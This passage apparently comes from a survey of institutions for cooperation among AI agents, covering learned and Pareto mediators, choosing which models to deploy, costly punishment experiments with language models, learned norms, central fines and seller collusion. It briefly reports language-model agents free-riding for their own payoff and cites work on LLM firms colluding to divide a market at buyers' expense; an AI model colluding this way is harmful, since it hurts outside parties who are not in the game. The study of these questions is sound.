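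Some games need a lottery to be fair. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A lone entrant earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each and a firm that stays out earns nothing. A coin toss for the market would give each firm an expected 5, but neither would trust the other to toss the coin. They can instead run the lottery jointly. Each firm submits a number between 0 and 1, and the part of the sum after the decimal point decides who enters. As long as one firm draws its number uniformly at random, the other can't bias the result.

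### Mediators that learn their plan

To write a mediator's plan by hand, a designer has to know the game. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained a mediator by reinforcement learning, alongside the agents. Each agent can also choose to delegate to the mediator as one of its actions, and it learns only from its own rewards. The mediator's reward is the sum of the delegators' rewards. Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator that only maximises this sum "naive".

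A naive mediator is enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator. When they could delegate to one, each did so about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% of the time when only one did.

With three players, one can gain by free-riding on the other two. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, with payoffs measured as gains over keeping the endowment, each player gains 1 if all three contribute. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3 and the third gains 4/3. The naive mediator contributes for any two players who delegate, because both are better off that way, so the third prefers to stay out and gain 4/3 instead of 1.

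Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. Let V_i(C) be the total reward that agent i expects when the group C has delegated. On average over the groups that may form,

- a delegator must do at least as well as it would by leaving: V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i);
- an outsider must do no better than it would by joining: V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C).

During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while the agents' expected rewards violate the constraint and falls once they satisfy it by a margin. For the constraint on outsiders, the mediator subtracts the outsiders' rewards from its own, in proportion to that constraint's weight.

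In the three-player game, the best plan under these constraints is to contribute with a probability of 0.75 when only two agents delegate. The outsider then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, exactly what it would get by joining. The price is that the two delegators expect 0.25 each instead of 1/3. The trained mediator came close, with a probability of 0.774. Its advantage over the naive mediator was much greater in larger groups, as the average rewards show on a scale from 0 to 1:

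| Players | Multiplier | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

In both larger games, each contributed unit returns 0.2 to every player, so a group of delegators gains by contributing only if it has at least six members. Agents delegated to the naive mediator only 16% of the time with ten players and 12% with twenty-five, or about two or three delegators at once, so they probably rarely experienced a group large enough to be worth joining. With the constrained mediator, the rates were 96% and 93%.

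The constraint on delegators matters when players are in different positions. Ivanov and colleagues take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 and let player 2 sacrifice itself, which gives 5 points to player 1 and none to player 2. A naive mediator chooses the sacrifice because 5 is the highest total. Player 2 can get 1 point by defecting, so it hardly ever delegates, and both players defect.

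The best plan that player 2 will accept is for the mediator to choose at random, with equal probability, between cooperating for both players and sacrificing player 2. Player 2 then expects 1 point and player 1 expects 3.5. The constrained mediator learned a split of about 60 to 40, and welfare reached 4.35 out of a possible 4.5. Under the best plan, player 1 gets the entire gain, much like the proposer of a contract. A contract could do better here, because player 1 could pay player 2 for the sacrifice every time and the two would share all 5 points.

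The length of delegation also matters. In a two-step game, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, then 2 each in the second step, while mutual defection gives both agents 0 in each step. When the agents could delegate one step at a time, the first agent delegated in only about 1% of first steps. When delegation covered both steps, it delegated 99% of the time, because it earned 1 point in total. In a three-player public goods game of ten rounds, the constrained mediator's average reward rose from 0.478 when agents delegated round by round to 0.986 when they delegated for the whole game.

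These are small games with a known best outcome, chosen to isolate the problem of incentives. They don't show whether a mediator could learn a good plan and keep agents willing to delegate in an environment where good plans are hard to find.

### The Pareto mediator

Under the plans described so far, delegators may have to give something up when somebody refuses. McAleer and colleagues show how large this loss can be with a "punishing mediator", which uses all the delegators to make refusers as badly off as possible. On a platform for restaurant reservations, it would respond to a single refusal by sending everyone else to the refuser's restaurant. Nobody suffers this loss if everyone delegates, but agents who are still learning seldom all delegate at once.

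Their Pareto mediator never uses delegators in this way. Each player submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator works out what each delegator would get if everyone played the submitted actions. It then picks the actions for the delegators that give them the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both submit "defect" and delegate, their submitted actions would give them 1 each, so the mediator cooperates for both and each gets 2. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector.

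In two-player games, submitting an action to the Pareto mediator and delegating is never worse than playing that action directly. This guarantee fails with more players because the mediator protects delegators from loss but does not discourage free riding. In the three-player public goods game above, it would contribute for two delegators, since each gains 1/3, and the third player would again get 4/3 by staying out.

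McAleer and colleagues compared the two designs in simulations. In random two-player, two-action games, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator, but it fell further behind as they added players or actions. In a two-player version of Cleanup, the game with apples and a polluted river, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. An agent that tried the punishing mediator usually did so when the other agent refused to delegate, and both then earned little.

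The restaurant simulation tested how a mediator performs when its information is wrong. It used ratings from Yelp, a review site, to estimate how much each user would like each of 300 restaurants. The Pareto mediator did almost as well as a central planner when these estimates matched users' true tastes. It did much better than the planner when tastes the platform could not see outweighed the estimates, because the planner sent many users to places they disliked, while the mediator let users keep their own choice.

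### A mediator that only chooses the leader

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives the mediator much less control. In its games, one agent leads at each step and the others respond in a predictable way. The mediator only selects the leader, aiming to raise the total reward of the worst-off agent.

In one version of Chicken, the leader gets 7 points and the follower gets 2 if the leader goes straight, but both get 6 if the leader brakes. Two selfish agents who take turns leading over four steps would go straight each time they led and end with 18 points each, whereas each would get 24 if the leader always braked. The mediator keeps a record of past rewards and can choose an agent to lead again if it led fairly. This gives selfish agents a reason to brake, since doing so can let them lead in later steps.

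This incentive disappears in the last step, when there is no later turn to win. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to move reward between agents at the end of the game. With this threat, agents reached the fairest possible result in Chicken with two and four players, and came close to it in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A fixed leader, strict alternation and a vote among the agents all did worse. Without the threat, leaders behaved fairly until the last step, when they acted selfishly.

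The agents in this scheme control their own actions but cannot opt out of the mediator's choice of leader or the final transfer. The scheme therefore lacks the voluntary participation in Monderer and Tennenholtz's definition, and the final transfer is closer to a penalty imposed by an authority.

### Mediating the choice of agents

People who send AI agents to act for them make a strategic choice before the agents meet. They pick a model, write its instructions and decide which tools it may use, and the best choice often depends on what others pick. The position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, Technion, 2025, revised 2026) treats this stage as a separate game. The players are the people or firms that deploy agents, their actions are the agents available to them, and their payoffs are what they expect to earn once the agents interact,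 minus the cost of the agents.

In one example, two parties deploy bargaining agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use the cheap model and party 2 adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23, but neither has a reason to make that choice alone.

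The mediators that Madmon and Tennenholtz propose for this stage restrict the available agents, pay for certain choices, recommend choices or control what the parties know, but they leave the decisions to the parties. Payments and recommendations work well for coordination problems. Suppose each party picks a communication format for its agent, and the payoffs are 5 and 3 if both pick free-form language, 3 and 5 if both pick a structured format, and −2 each if they differ. A mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both gives each party an expected payoff of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

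Alternatively, the mediator can promise each party 8 points if it alone picks free-form language. Free-form language is then dominant for both, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. But Tennenholtz notes that the mediator can avoid paying only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such promises produce cooperation only if the mediator actually pays, whereas a mediator that takes over the players' moves can produce it without payments.

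To test this on data from real models, Madmon and Tennenholtz used GLEE, a benchmark that includes bargaining between language models. They set up a game in which two people each choose one of 13 models, and the payoffs are the average results for that pairing. In the only equilibrium, one person picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a welfare of about 0.073. Restricting both people to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised equilibrium welfare by 11%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no mediator. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for people who follow the advice, raised welfare by about 30%. The vouchers had an expected cost of 10% of the original welfare, paid from outside the game.

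These gains were calculated from a table of average payoffs for models that newer ones have since replaced. No people chose agents under any of the schemes. The dependence on a single excluded model suggests that a platform would need good estimates of the payoffs and have to redo the calculation whenever a new model came out.

### Binding plans and visible delegation

Delegating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is safe because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. But a mediator that maximizes total welfare would depart from this plan if it could. Suppose player 1 has delegated and player 2 has defected. Total welfare is 2 if the mediator defects for player 1 and 3 if it cooperates, so it would cooperate and leave player 1 with nothing. A player who foresaw this would not delegate, so the plan must be binding on the mediator as well as public. The learned mediators of Ivanov and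 colleagues don't have this particular incentive because their reward counts only the agents who have delegated.

The mediator must also know who has really delegated. A player might hand over its move and then secretly override it, for example if it still had the password to its trading account. Overriding the mediator's cooperation with defection earns 3 instead of 2 against an honest delegator, and 1 instead of 0 against another cheat, so players face the same dilemma again when they choose whether to delegate honestly. Honest delegation earns less than open defection once more than half of the apparent delegators cheat. Ivanov and colleagues prevent this by having the mediator carry out the delegators' actions centrally, and they mention cryptography as a possible alternative.

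Some designs need still more information. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, studies how the information a mediator has affects the outcomes it can support. Before it acts, the Pareto mediator has to see the actions of players who have not delegated and estimate everyone's payoffs. A platform that handles all the reservations in a city may have this information, but a mediator between agents on separate systems usually would not.

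### A mediator with interests of its own

In most of these models, the mediator is designed to produce high welfare or a fair outcome. But an owner who wants to make money could charge each player 0.9 points when both delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player would keep 1.1 points, more than the 1 from mutual defection, so both would still have a reason to delegate, and the owner would take 1.8 of the 2 points that cooperation adds.

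An owner can also favour player 1 without charging a fee. The plan could have both players cooperate 55% of the time and have player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates the other 45%. Player 2's expected payoff would be 1.1 and player 1's would be 2.45. Player 2 would still do better by delegating than by refusing, although total welfare would be lower than under the fair plan. The freedom to refuse limits how badly a mediator can treat a player, but the owner still decides who gets most of the gains.

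In larger games that limit can weaken, because the mediator can use its delegators to punish players who refuse to delegate. In the restaurant simulation, a restaurant assigns its tables by lot when too many users turn up. If a punishing mediator sends ten delegators to a restaurant where the refuser has booked the only table, the refuser's chance of eating drops from certainty to 1 in 11. The refuser can still act as in the base game but can no longer count on the same payoff. Competition between mediators might help if players could easily switch and enough of them switched together.

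The users in that simulation could protect themselves from a mistaken mediator because they played many rounds and learned whether delegating benefited them. Somebody who delegates a single important decision has no such record. McAleer and colleagues warn that central planning concentrates power and is vulnerable to malicious attack, and a mediator to which almost everyone delegates is close to being a central planner.

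Conflicts of interest are easier to hide when the mediator acts at the design stage. A platform that limits customers to one family of models may raise welfare, as in the Gemini calculation, but its aim may be to sell those models. Madmon and Tennenholtz allow for a platform that pursues its own objective by choosing what to tell the people who build agents. They recommend mediation that people can inspect and understand, and suggest counting affected outsiders, such as toolmakers, as players in the game. They also suggest requiring that no party end up worse off. This requirement would rule out one of their own remedies, because banning the price tool in the bargaining example raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers party 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85.

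## Peer punishment and the problem of who pays for it

Peer punishment needs no third party, whereas a contract needs someone to enforce its payments and a mediator needs an owner who keeps to the published plan. The players punish each other, but punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each player would rather leave it to someone else.

### The price of deterring a free rider

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models play a public goods game in groups of seven. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to every member. An agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets 4.6 back from its own contribution, so it would end the round with 15.4 more if it contributed nothing.

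An agent that spends a punishment token loses 1, and its target loses 3. A free rider punished with five tokens loses 15, which still leaves it slightly better off than if it had contributed. With six tokens it loses 18, which is more than it gained by free riding, so an agent does better to contribute if it expects each of the other six to spend one token on punishing it. The table shows payoffs for a single round.

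| | Free rider | Each of the other six | All seven together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 | 224 |
| One withholds, nobody punishes | 47.4 | 27.4 | 212 |
| One withholds, the others spend one token each | 29.4 | 26.4 | 188 |

The group loses 12 tokens to free-riding and another 24 to punishing it. Punishment therefore benefits the group only if the threat alone deters free-riding or if punishing raises later contributions.

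If the agents play the game only once, the threat of punishment is as empty as it was in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The contributions are already in the pot, so an agent gains nothing by spending a token on punishment. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody contributes and nobody punishes. The same is true of a game with a known number of rounds. Nobody contributes or punishes in the last round, whatever happened before, so nothing an agent does in the second-to-last round can change how the others act in the last. Agents therefore have no reason to contribute or punish in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

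Without a known last round, punishment can pay for itself. If being punished once makes a free rider contribute all 20 tokens in every later round, each of the other six members gains 4.6 tokens per round. A member who paid for all six punishment tokens alone would recover the cost in two rounds, but the other five would gain the same 4.6 per round without paying anything. Benefiting from the cooperation that punishment brings while leaving its cost to others is called second-order free-riding. It is a milder problem than free-riding on contributions, because a member who is sure that nobody else will punish may still gain by doing so. But a member who thinks somebody else might punish does better to wait, and if all six wait, the free rider goes unpunished.

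People often pay to punish others. In public goods experiments without sanctions, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline. Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and punishment in public goods experiments* (2000) studied costly punishment as a way to sustain them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006) let people choose in each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even those who had at first preferred the other. According to the figures that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use for comparison, 92.9% chose sanctions in the final periods. Contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens, and people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward.

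### Language models with a choice of institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk's experiment. In each of 15 rounds, the seven agents chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed to that group's pot. All agents then received another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while punishment had the 1 to 3 ratio above. The agents could not talk, and the program reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular agent.

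The experiments ran from January to March 2025, and newer models have since outperformed all those tested. In the table, an agent counts as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Payoffs include the 20 second-stage tokens, so if nobody punishes, an agent earns 52 per round when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Mean payoff |
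|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
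| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All of them contributed less on average than any of the four conventional models. The contributions of o1-mini fell toward zero over the rounds as its agents left the group with sanctions. One of its agents in the group without sanctions correctly explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents running o1-preview switched back and forth between contributing and free-riding. Because of the cost, the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, while the other models had five runs each.

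Every model preferred rewards to punishment, whereas people had preferred punishment. In principle, rewards could also deter free riding. If each contributor received 16 tokens in rewards and a free rider received none, withholding would no longer be profitable. But whenever everyone cooperated, each agent would have to give away 16 of its 20 second-stage tokens, and a selfish agent would keep them. A threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies. However, rewards only move tokens between agents, so they don't make the group poorer.

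The payoffs show how much punishment reduced earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so agents that contribute 14.9 on average should earn 48.9 if nobody punishes. The GPT-4o-mini agents earned 41.4. Punishment is the only move in the game that destroys tokens, so it must account for the difference. These agents contributed more than GPT-4o agents and never free-rode, but earned only slightly more than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. With o3-mini at high effort, agents earned 37.0, which is less than they would have earned without any cooperation. GPT-4o agents almost never punished and earned the most of any model, although they contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama agents.

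It is harder to tell whether sanctions caused any of the cooperation. The prompts described the rules and asked for a decision but deliberately set no goal, so a model that contributed everything may have been trying to help the group, and one that free-rode may have treated maximising its own tokens as the task. The results therefore reflect both each model's default aims and its response to the institution. All agents could also choose sanctions in every round, so there was no comparison with a game in which nobody could.

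Some follow-up runs suggest that the threat of punishment mattered little, at least to Llama. Its agents contributed between 92% and 94% of their tokens whether a punishment took 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher, 1 from each, or 3 from each. For o1-mini, raising the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 2.5 reduced the gain from withholding everything from 15.4 to 12.9 tokens, but its mean contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each variation only once, so small differences between them mean little. They interpret the stability as a sign that each model has a lasting disposition. This is probably right, but an institution can hardly change a disposition that hardly responds to payoffs.

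### The same game with and without punishment

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, supplies the missing comparison. A level-k player reasons k steps ahead about what the others will do. The working draft, dated June 2026, covers six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. Groups of four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every member, so an agent gains 12 tokens by withholding everything. In the punishment condition, each agent sees the others' contributions and can then assign up to 10 punishment tokens to each of them, and the targets do not learn who punished them. Four punishment tokens exactly cancel the 12-token gain.

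In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the models, it slightly lowered contributions at every size. The last column gives the change in punishment received per additional token the target contributed, so a positive number means agents punished generous members more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Punishment per token contributed |
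|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In three of the six model sizes, agents mostly punished the wrong members. Deterrence requires punishing low contributors, and only the largest model clearly did so, but its contributions did not rise either.

People also sometimes punish cooperators. One explanation is that free riders take revenge on cooperators who punished them earlier. To test this, Teo correlated the punishment agents received in one round with the punishment they gave in the next, and found almost no relation at any model size (between −0.13 and 0.12). Teo concludes that the models punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. The first-round results support this for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, which punished high contributors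 before there was anything to avenge. The 7-billion-parameter model did the opposite in the first round and punished high contributors only later, so reflex doesn't explain its behaviour.

The word "punishment" might itself have lowered contributions, so Teo described the same sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or punishment, always at a cost of 1 token to remove 3. (The figures in the table come from the "deduction" version.) Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions. At 14 billion parameters, the final contribution was 10.7 with "punishment" and 5.9 with the neutral "points", while at 7 billion it was 12.6 with "punishment" and 16.0 with "fee". Teo attributes the drop in cooperation to the sanction's economic cost rather than its name. But the name evidently mattered too, since changing it moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, about twice the largest drop that the punishment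 stage caused.

The prompts may explain part of the failure. Those that ask for a contribution don't mention punishment, which appears only in a separate prompt after everyone has contributed. An agent may therefore have chosen its contribution without knowing that others could punish it, in which case the threat could not have deterred it. Without punishment, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human groups but stayed level or rose among the models, so there was less decline for punishment to reverse. The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read a model's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. The experiment is good evidence that adding a punishment stage doesn't reliably produce useful punishment, but weaker evidence about how models respond to a threat they understand. Results from models of this size are also weak evidence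 about the strongest models available today.

### Agents instructed to punish

In both experiments, the models decided whether to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues instead assigned each agent a strategy by prompt and studied which strategies spread. They took the strategies from the mathematical model in Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992).

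The agents, all running Llama-3-70B, face the diner's dilemma. Four of them eat together and split the bill equally, and each chooses a budget meal or a premium one. An agent that orders the premium meal enjoys all of it but pays only a quarter of the extra cost. There are four strategies:

- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until somebody punishes it and the budget meal from then on.
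- An easy-going cooperator always orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish, including those that let non-punishers off.

An easy-going cooperator is a second-order free rider because it cooperates but leaves the punishing to others. Boyd and Richerson's remedy is the moralist, which also punishes agents that fail to punish. Suppose punishing takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target. An easy-going agent saves 1 point each time it lets a defector off, but loses 3 if even one moralist notices. Moralists keep punishing because other moralists would punish them if they stopped. Punishment therefore sustains itself as long as enough agents are moralists.

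After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent is d points ahead, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). That is 50% when the two are level and 88% when the other agent is 2 points ahead.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six ten-round simulations with eight agents each, combining two starting mixes of strategies with three punishment settings. When they left the model to decide how much the punisher gave up and how much the target lost, reluctant cooperators took over under both mixes, in one case by the second round. When the punisher gave up 1 point to take 3 or 6 from the target, cooperating strategies displaced reluctant cooperators in all four simulations. Moralists took over in two of these and remained alongside cooperator-punishers in the other two. Once nobody defects, neither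 strategy has anyone to punish and both earn the same, so agents switch between them at random.

The models followed their assigned strategies without error when deciding what to order. This shows that they can carry out an instruction to punish, but not that they would punish without one. The simulations assign some agents to punish at a loss to themselves, and test whether those agents can compete with the rest. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary. They ran one simulation per setting, and in a population of eight, a strategy that only one agent follows can disappear by chance.

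Boyd and Richerson's title, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups," warns that punishment can sustain more than cooperation. A moralist punishes whoever breaks a rule and whoever tolerates the breach, whether or not the rule is useful, so the same strategy could sustain a rule that everyone must order the premium meal.

### Learning agents and arbitrary rules

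Reinforcement learners start with no concept of punishment, so they learn to punish only if their rewards lead them to. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives agents a reward for punishing. Eight agents move around a two-dimensional world and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which berry caused the harm.

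Any agent can fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. When a berry is taboo, eating it marks the agent with a colour that only others can see, and firing at a marked agent earns the shooter 15 points instead. The group still loses 20 points overall each time a marked agent is hit, but second-order free-riding disappears because punishing is now in the shooter's own interest.

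The researchers compared three sets of rules. With no taboo, agents had to discover for themselves which berry was poisonous. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, they learned to avoid it better because the penalty immediately followed the mistake, and they earned more as a group even after losses from punishment. They earned still more when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule" because obeying it has no direct benefit.

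Their explanation is that enforcing rules and obeying them take different skills. An agent that has learned to spot marked agents and fire at them can enforce any taboo, but to comply it must learn which berries to avoid. A second taboo produces more marked agents and so more practice in enforcement. Reliable enforcement then makes it easier for every agent to learn what is forbidden, including the poisonous berry. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the improvement occurs in the middle stages of learning, which fits an explanation based on practice.

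The experiment is not a social dilemma, because berries are plentiful and an agent that eats the poisonous kind harms itself. It shows how agents learn to enforce and obey rules, but it doesn't show that punishment can stop them from exploiting each other. The reward for punishing also comes from outside the group. An agent receives 35 more points for firing at a marked agent than at an unmarked one, and no other agent gives up those points, so the scheme breaks CoopEval's condition that a mechanism must not create new payoff. To copy it, a platform would have to fund a bounty and decide who deserves to be marked. Köster and colleagues compare their arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official could declare an act unlawful but left it to the citizens to punish the offender.

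### A built-in motive to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied agents with no official to punish them. No behaviour is forbidden at the start. All agents can see whenever one agent punishes another or passes up the chance to. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a small neural network that estimates how likely the group is to punish another agent's behaviour.

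The agent then receives an internal reward, which exists only in its own training signal:

- a bonus if it punishes when the classifier puts the probability of group disapproval at one half or more;
- a penalty, normally twice as large as the bonus, if it punishes when the probability is lower;
- nothing if it does not punish.

The two test games are harder than a plain public goods game because the agents must agree on how to cooperate as well as do their share. In one, berries of a colour grow faster the more that colour dominates the field. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's own colour shows what work it did last, and grey usually means that it has been eating while others worked. An agent that is hit freezes for 25 steps, and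 if it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

Groups with the classifier and the internal reward settled more often on a single colour or kind of pollution. They also collected more reward than ordinary learners, counting the losses from being punished but not the internal reward. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from when and whom the agents punished, not from less punishment. Ordinary learners also fired at each other, often just to get a rival away from the food.

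When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from the punishments they saw themselves, groups still did better than ordinary learners but worse than with public records. Letting the classifiers learn throughout, instead of stopping after the usual fixed period, had a larger effect: the group's reward rose sharply early on and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody free-rides, there are no new examples of punished free riders, and the classifiers may stop predicting that the group disapproves of free riding.

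The agents copy whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early in training, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their design could select harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. The classifier predicts only what the group will punish, not whether the group would be better off punishing something else.

The internal reward is a value-side intervention, since it changes the agent's goals. The owner of a single agent would have a reason to leave the reward out, because an agent cannot move in the step in which it fires. Without the reward, that agent would have more time to eat while the others kept free riders in check. The people who build the agents, rather than the agents themselves, would then face the question of who bears the burden of punishing. The experiments compare whole groups with and without the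 reward, so they don't show how long punishment would last once some owners removed the reward.

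## Penalties imposed by a central authority

A central sanction removes second-order free-riding because an outside authority punishes the agents. In the seven-agent public goods game from the previous section, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20. If a program takes 0.8 tokens for every token withheld, the penalty is 16 tokens, which exceeds the gain, so contributing everything is the dominant strategy. This works even in a game played once, because the program applies the penalty automatically.

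Someone still has to pay for the authority. If it costs 7 tokens per round, it can collect 1 token from each agent in advance, so no agent can leave the others to pay. The free-rider problem then arises earlier, when someone has to set up the authority and give it the power to collect. A platform operator can do both by requiring agents to accept the authority and its power to collect as a condition of entry.

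To penalise the right agent, the authority needs persistent identities for the agents, evidence of what each one did, and a rule that maps the evidence to a penalty. The agent must also have something the authority can take away.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an agent gains g by defecting, the authority detects a defection with probability p, and the penalty is S. An agent that maximises its expected payoff complies if

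pS ≥ g.

With g at 15.4 tokens, a fine of 16 deters free riding only if the authority is almost certain to catch it. If the authority catches half of all free riders, the fine must be at least 30.9 tokens, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must be at least 154. A lone free rider ends the round with 47.4 tokens, so if the authority can take no more than that, it must catch about one free rider in three.

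Authorities also make mistakes. Let q be the probability of fining an agent that did contribute. Complying then carries an expected fine of qS, and the condition becomes

(p − q)S ≥ g.

The table applies this to the seven-agent game. The authority catches half the free riders, sets the lowest fine that deters them, and does not return the money to the group. If nobody contributed and there were no fines, each agent would end with 20.

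| Chance of fining a contributor | Lowest fine that deters | Expected fine for a contributor | Each agent's payoff if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 0 | 32 |
| 10% | 38.6 | 3.9 | 28.1 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 15.4 | 16.6 |

In the last row, everyone cooperates but ends up with less than if nobody had. At the lowest fine that deters free riding, a contributor expects to lose gq/(p − q), which depends on how well the evidence separates free riders from contributors. A higher fine only adds to that loss. The authority could keep the tokens in the group by sharing the fines equally among the agents, but a fined agent would then get back a seventh of its own fine, so the fine would have to be a sixth larger to deter free riding.

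An authority also cannot impose a penalty larger than what the agent would lose by leaving. If registering under a new name costs 1 token, an agent can avoid a fine of 30.9 tokens by re-registering, losing only that token and whatever its old name was worth. A deposit paid in advance prevents this, even if the authority never learns who owns the agent.

### When cooperation among sellers harms buyers

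Measuring welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs leaves out anyone who is affected by the game but does not play it, such as the buyers in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two firms and two products, taken from an earlier experiment in *Strategic collusion of LLM agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units sold. One firm makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

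In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other. The firms could instead divide the market, with each selling only its cheaper product in the most profitable quantity. The buyers' gain in the table is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| | Price | Units sold of each product | Profit per firm | Buyers' total gain |
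|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Market division | 70 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market raises the firms' joint profit by 711 and costs buyers 889. For the firms, this is cooperation in a social dilemma. A firm that breaks the arrangement by selling 20 units of the other's product earns 2,000 instead of 1,800, and the other firm loses 600. A contract that charged the firm more than 200 for doing so would keep both firms to the arrangement, just as a contract can protect a fishery. Because the arrangement harms buyers, an institution meant to serve them has to break it up.

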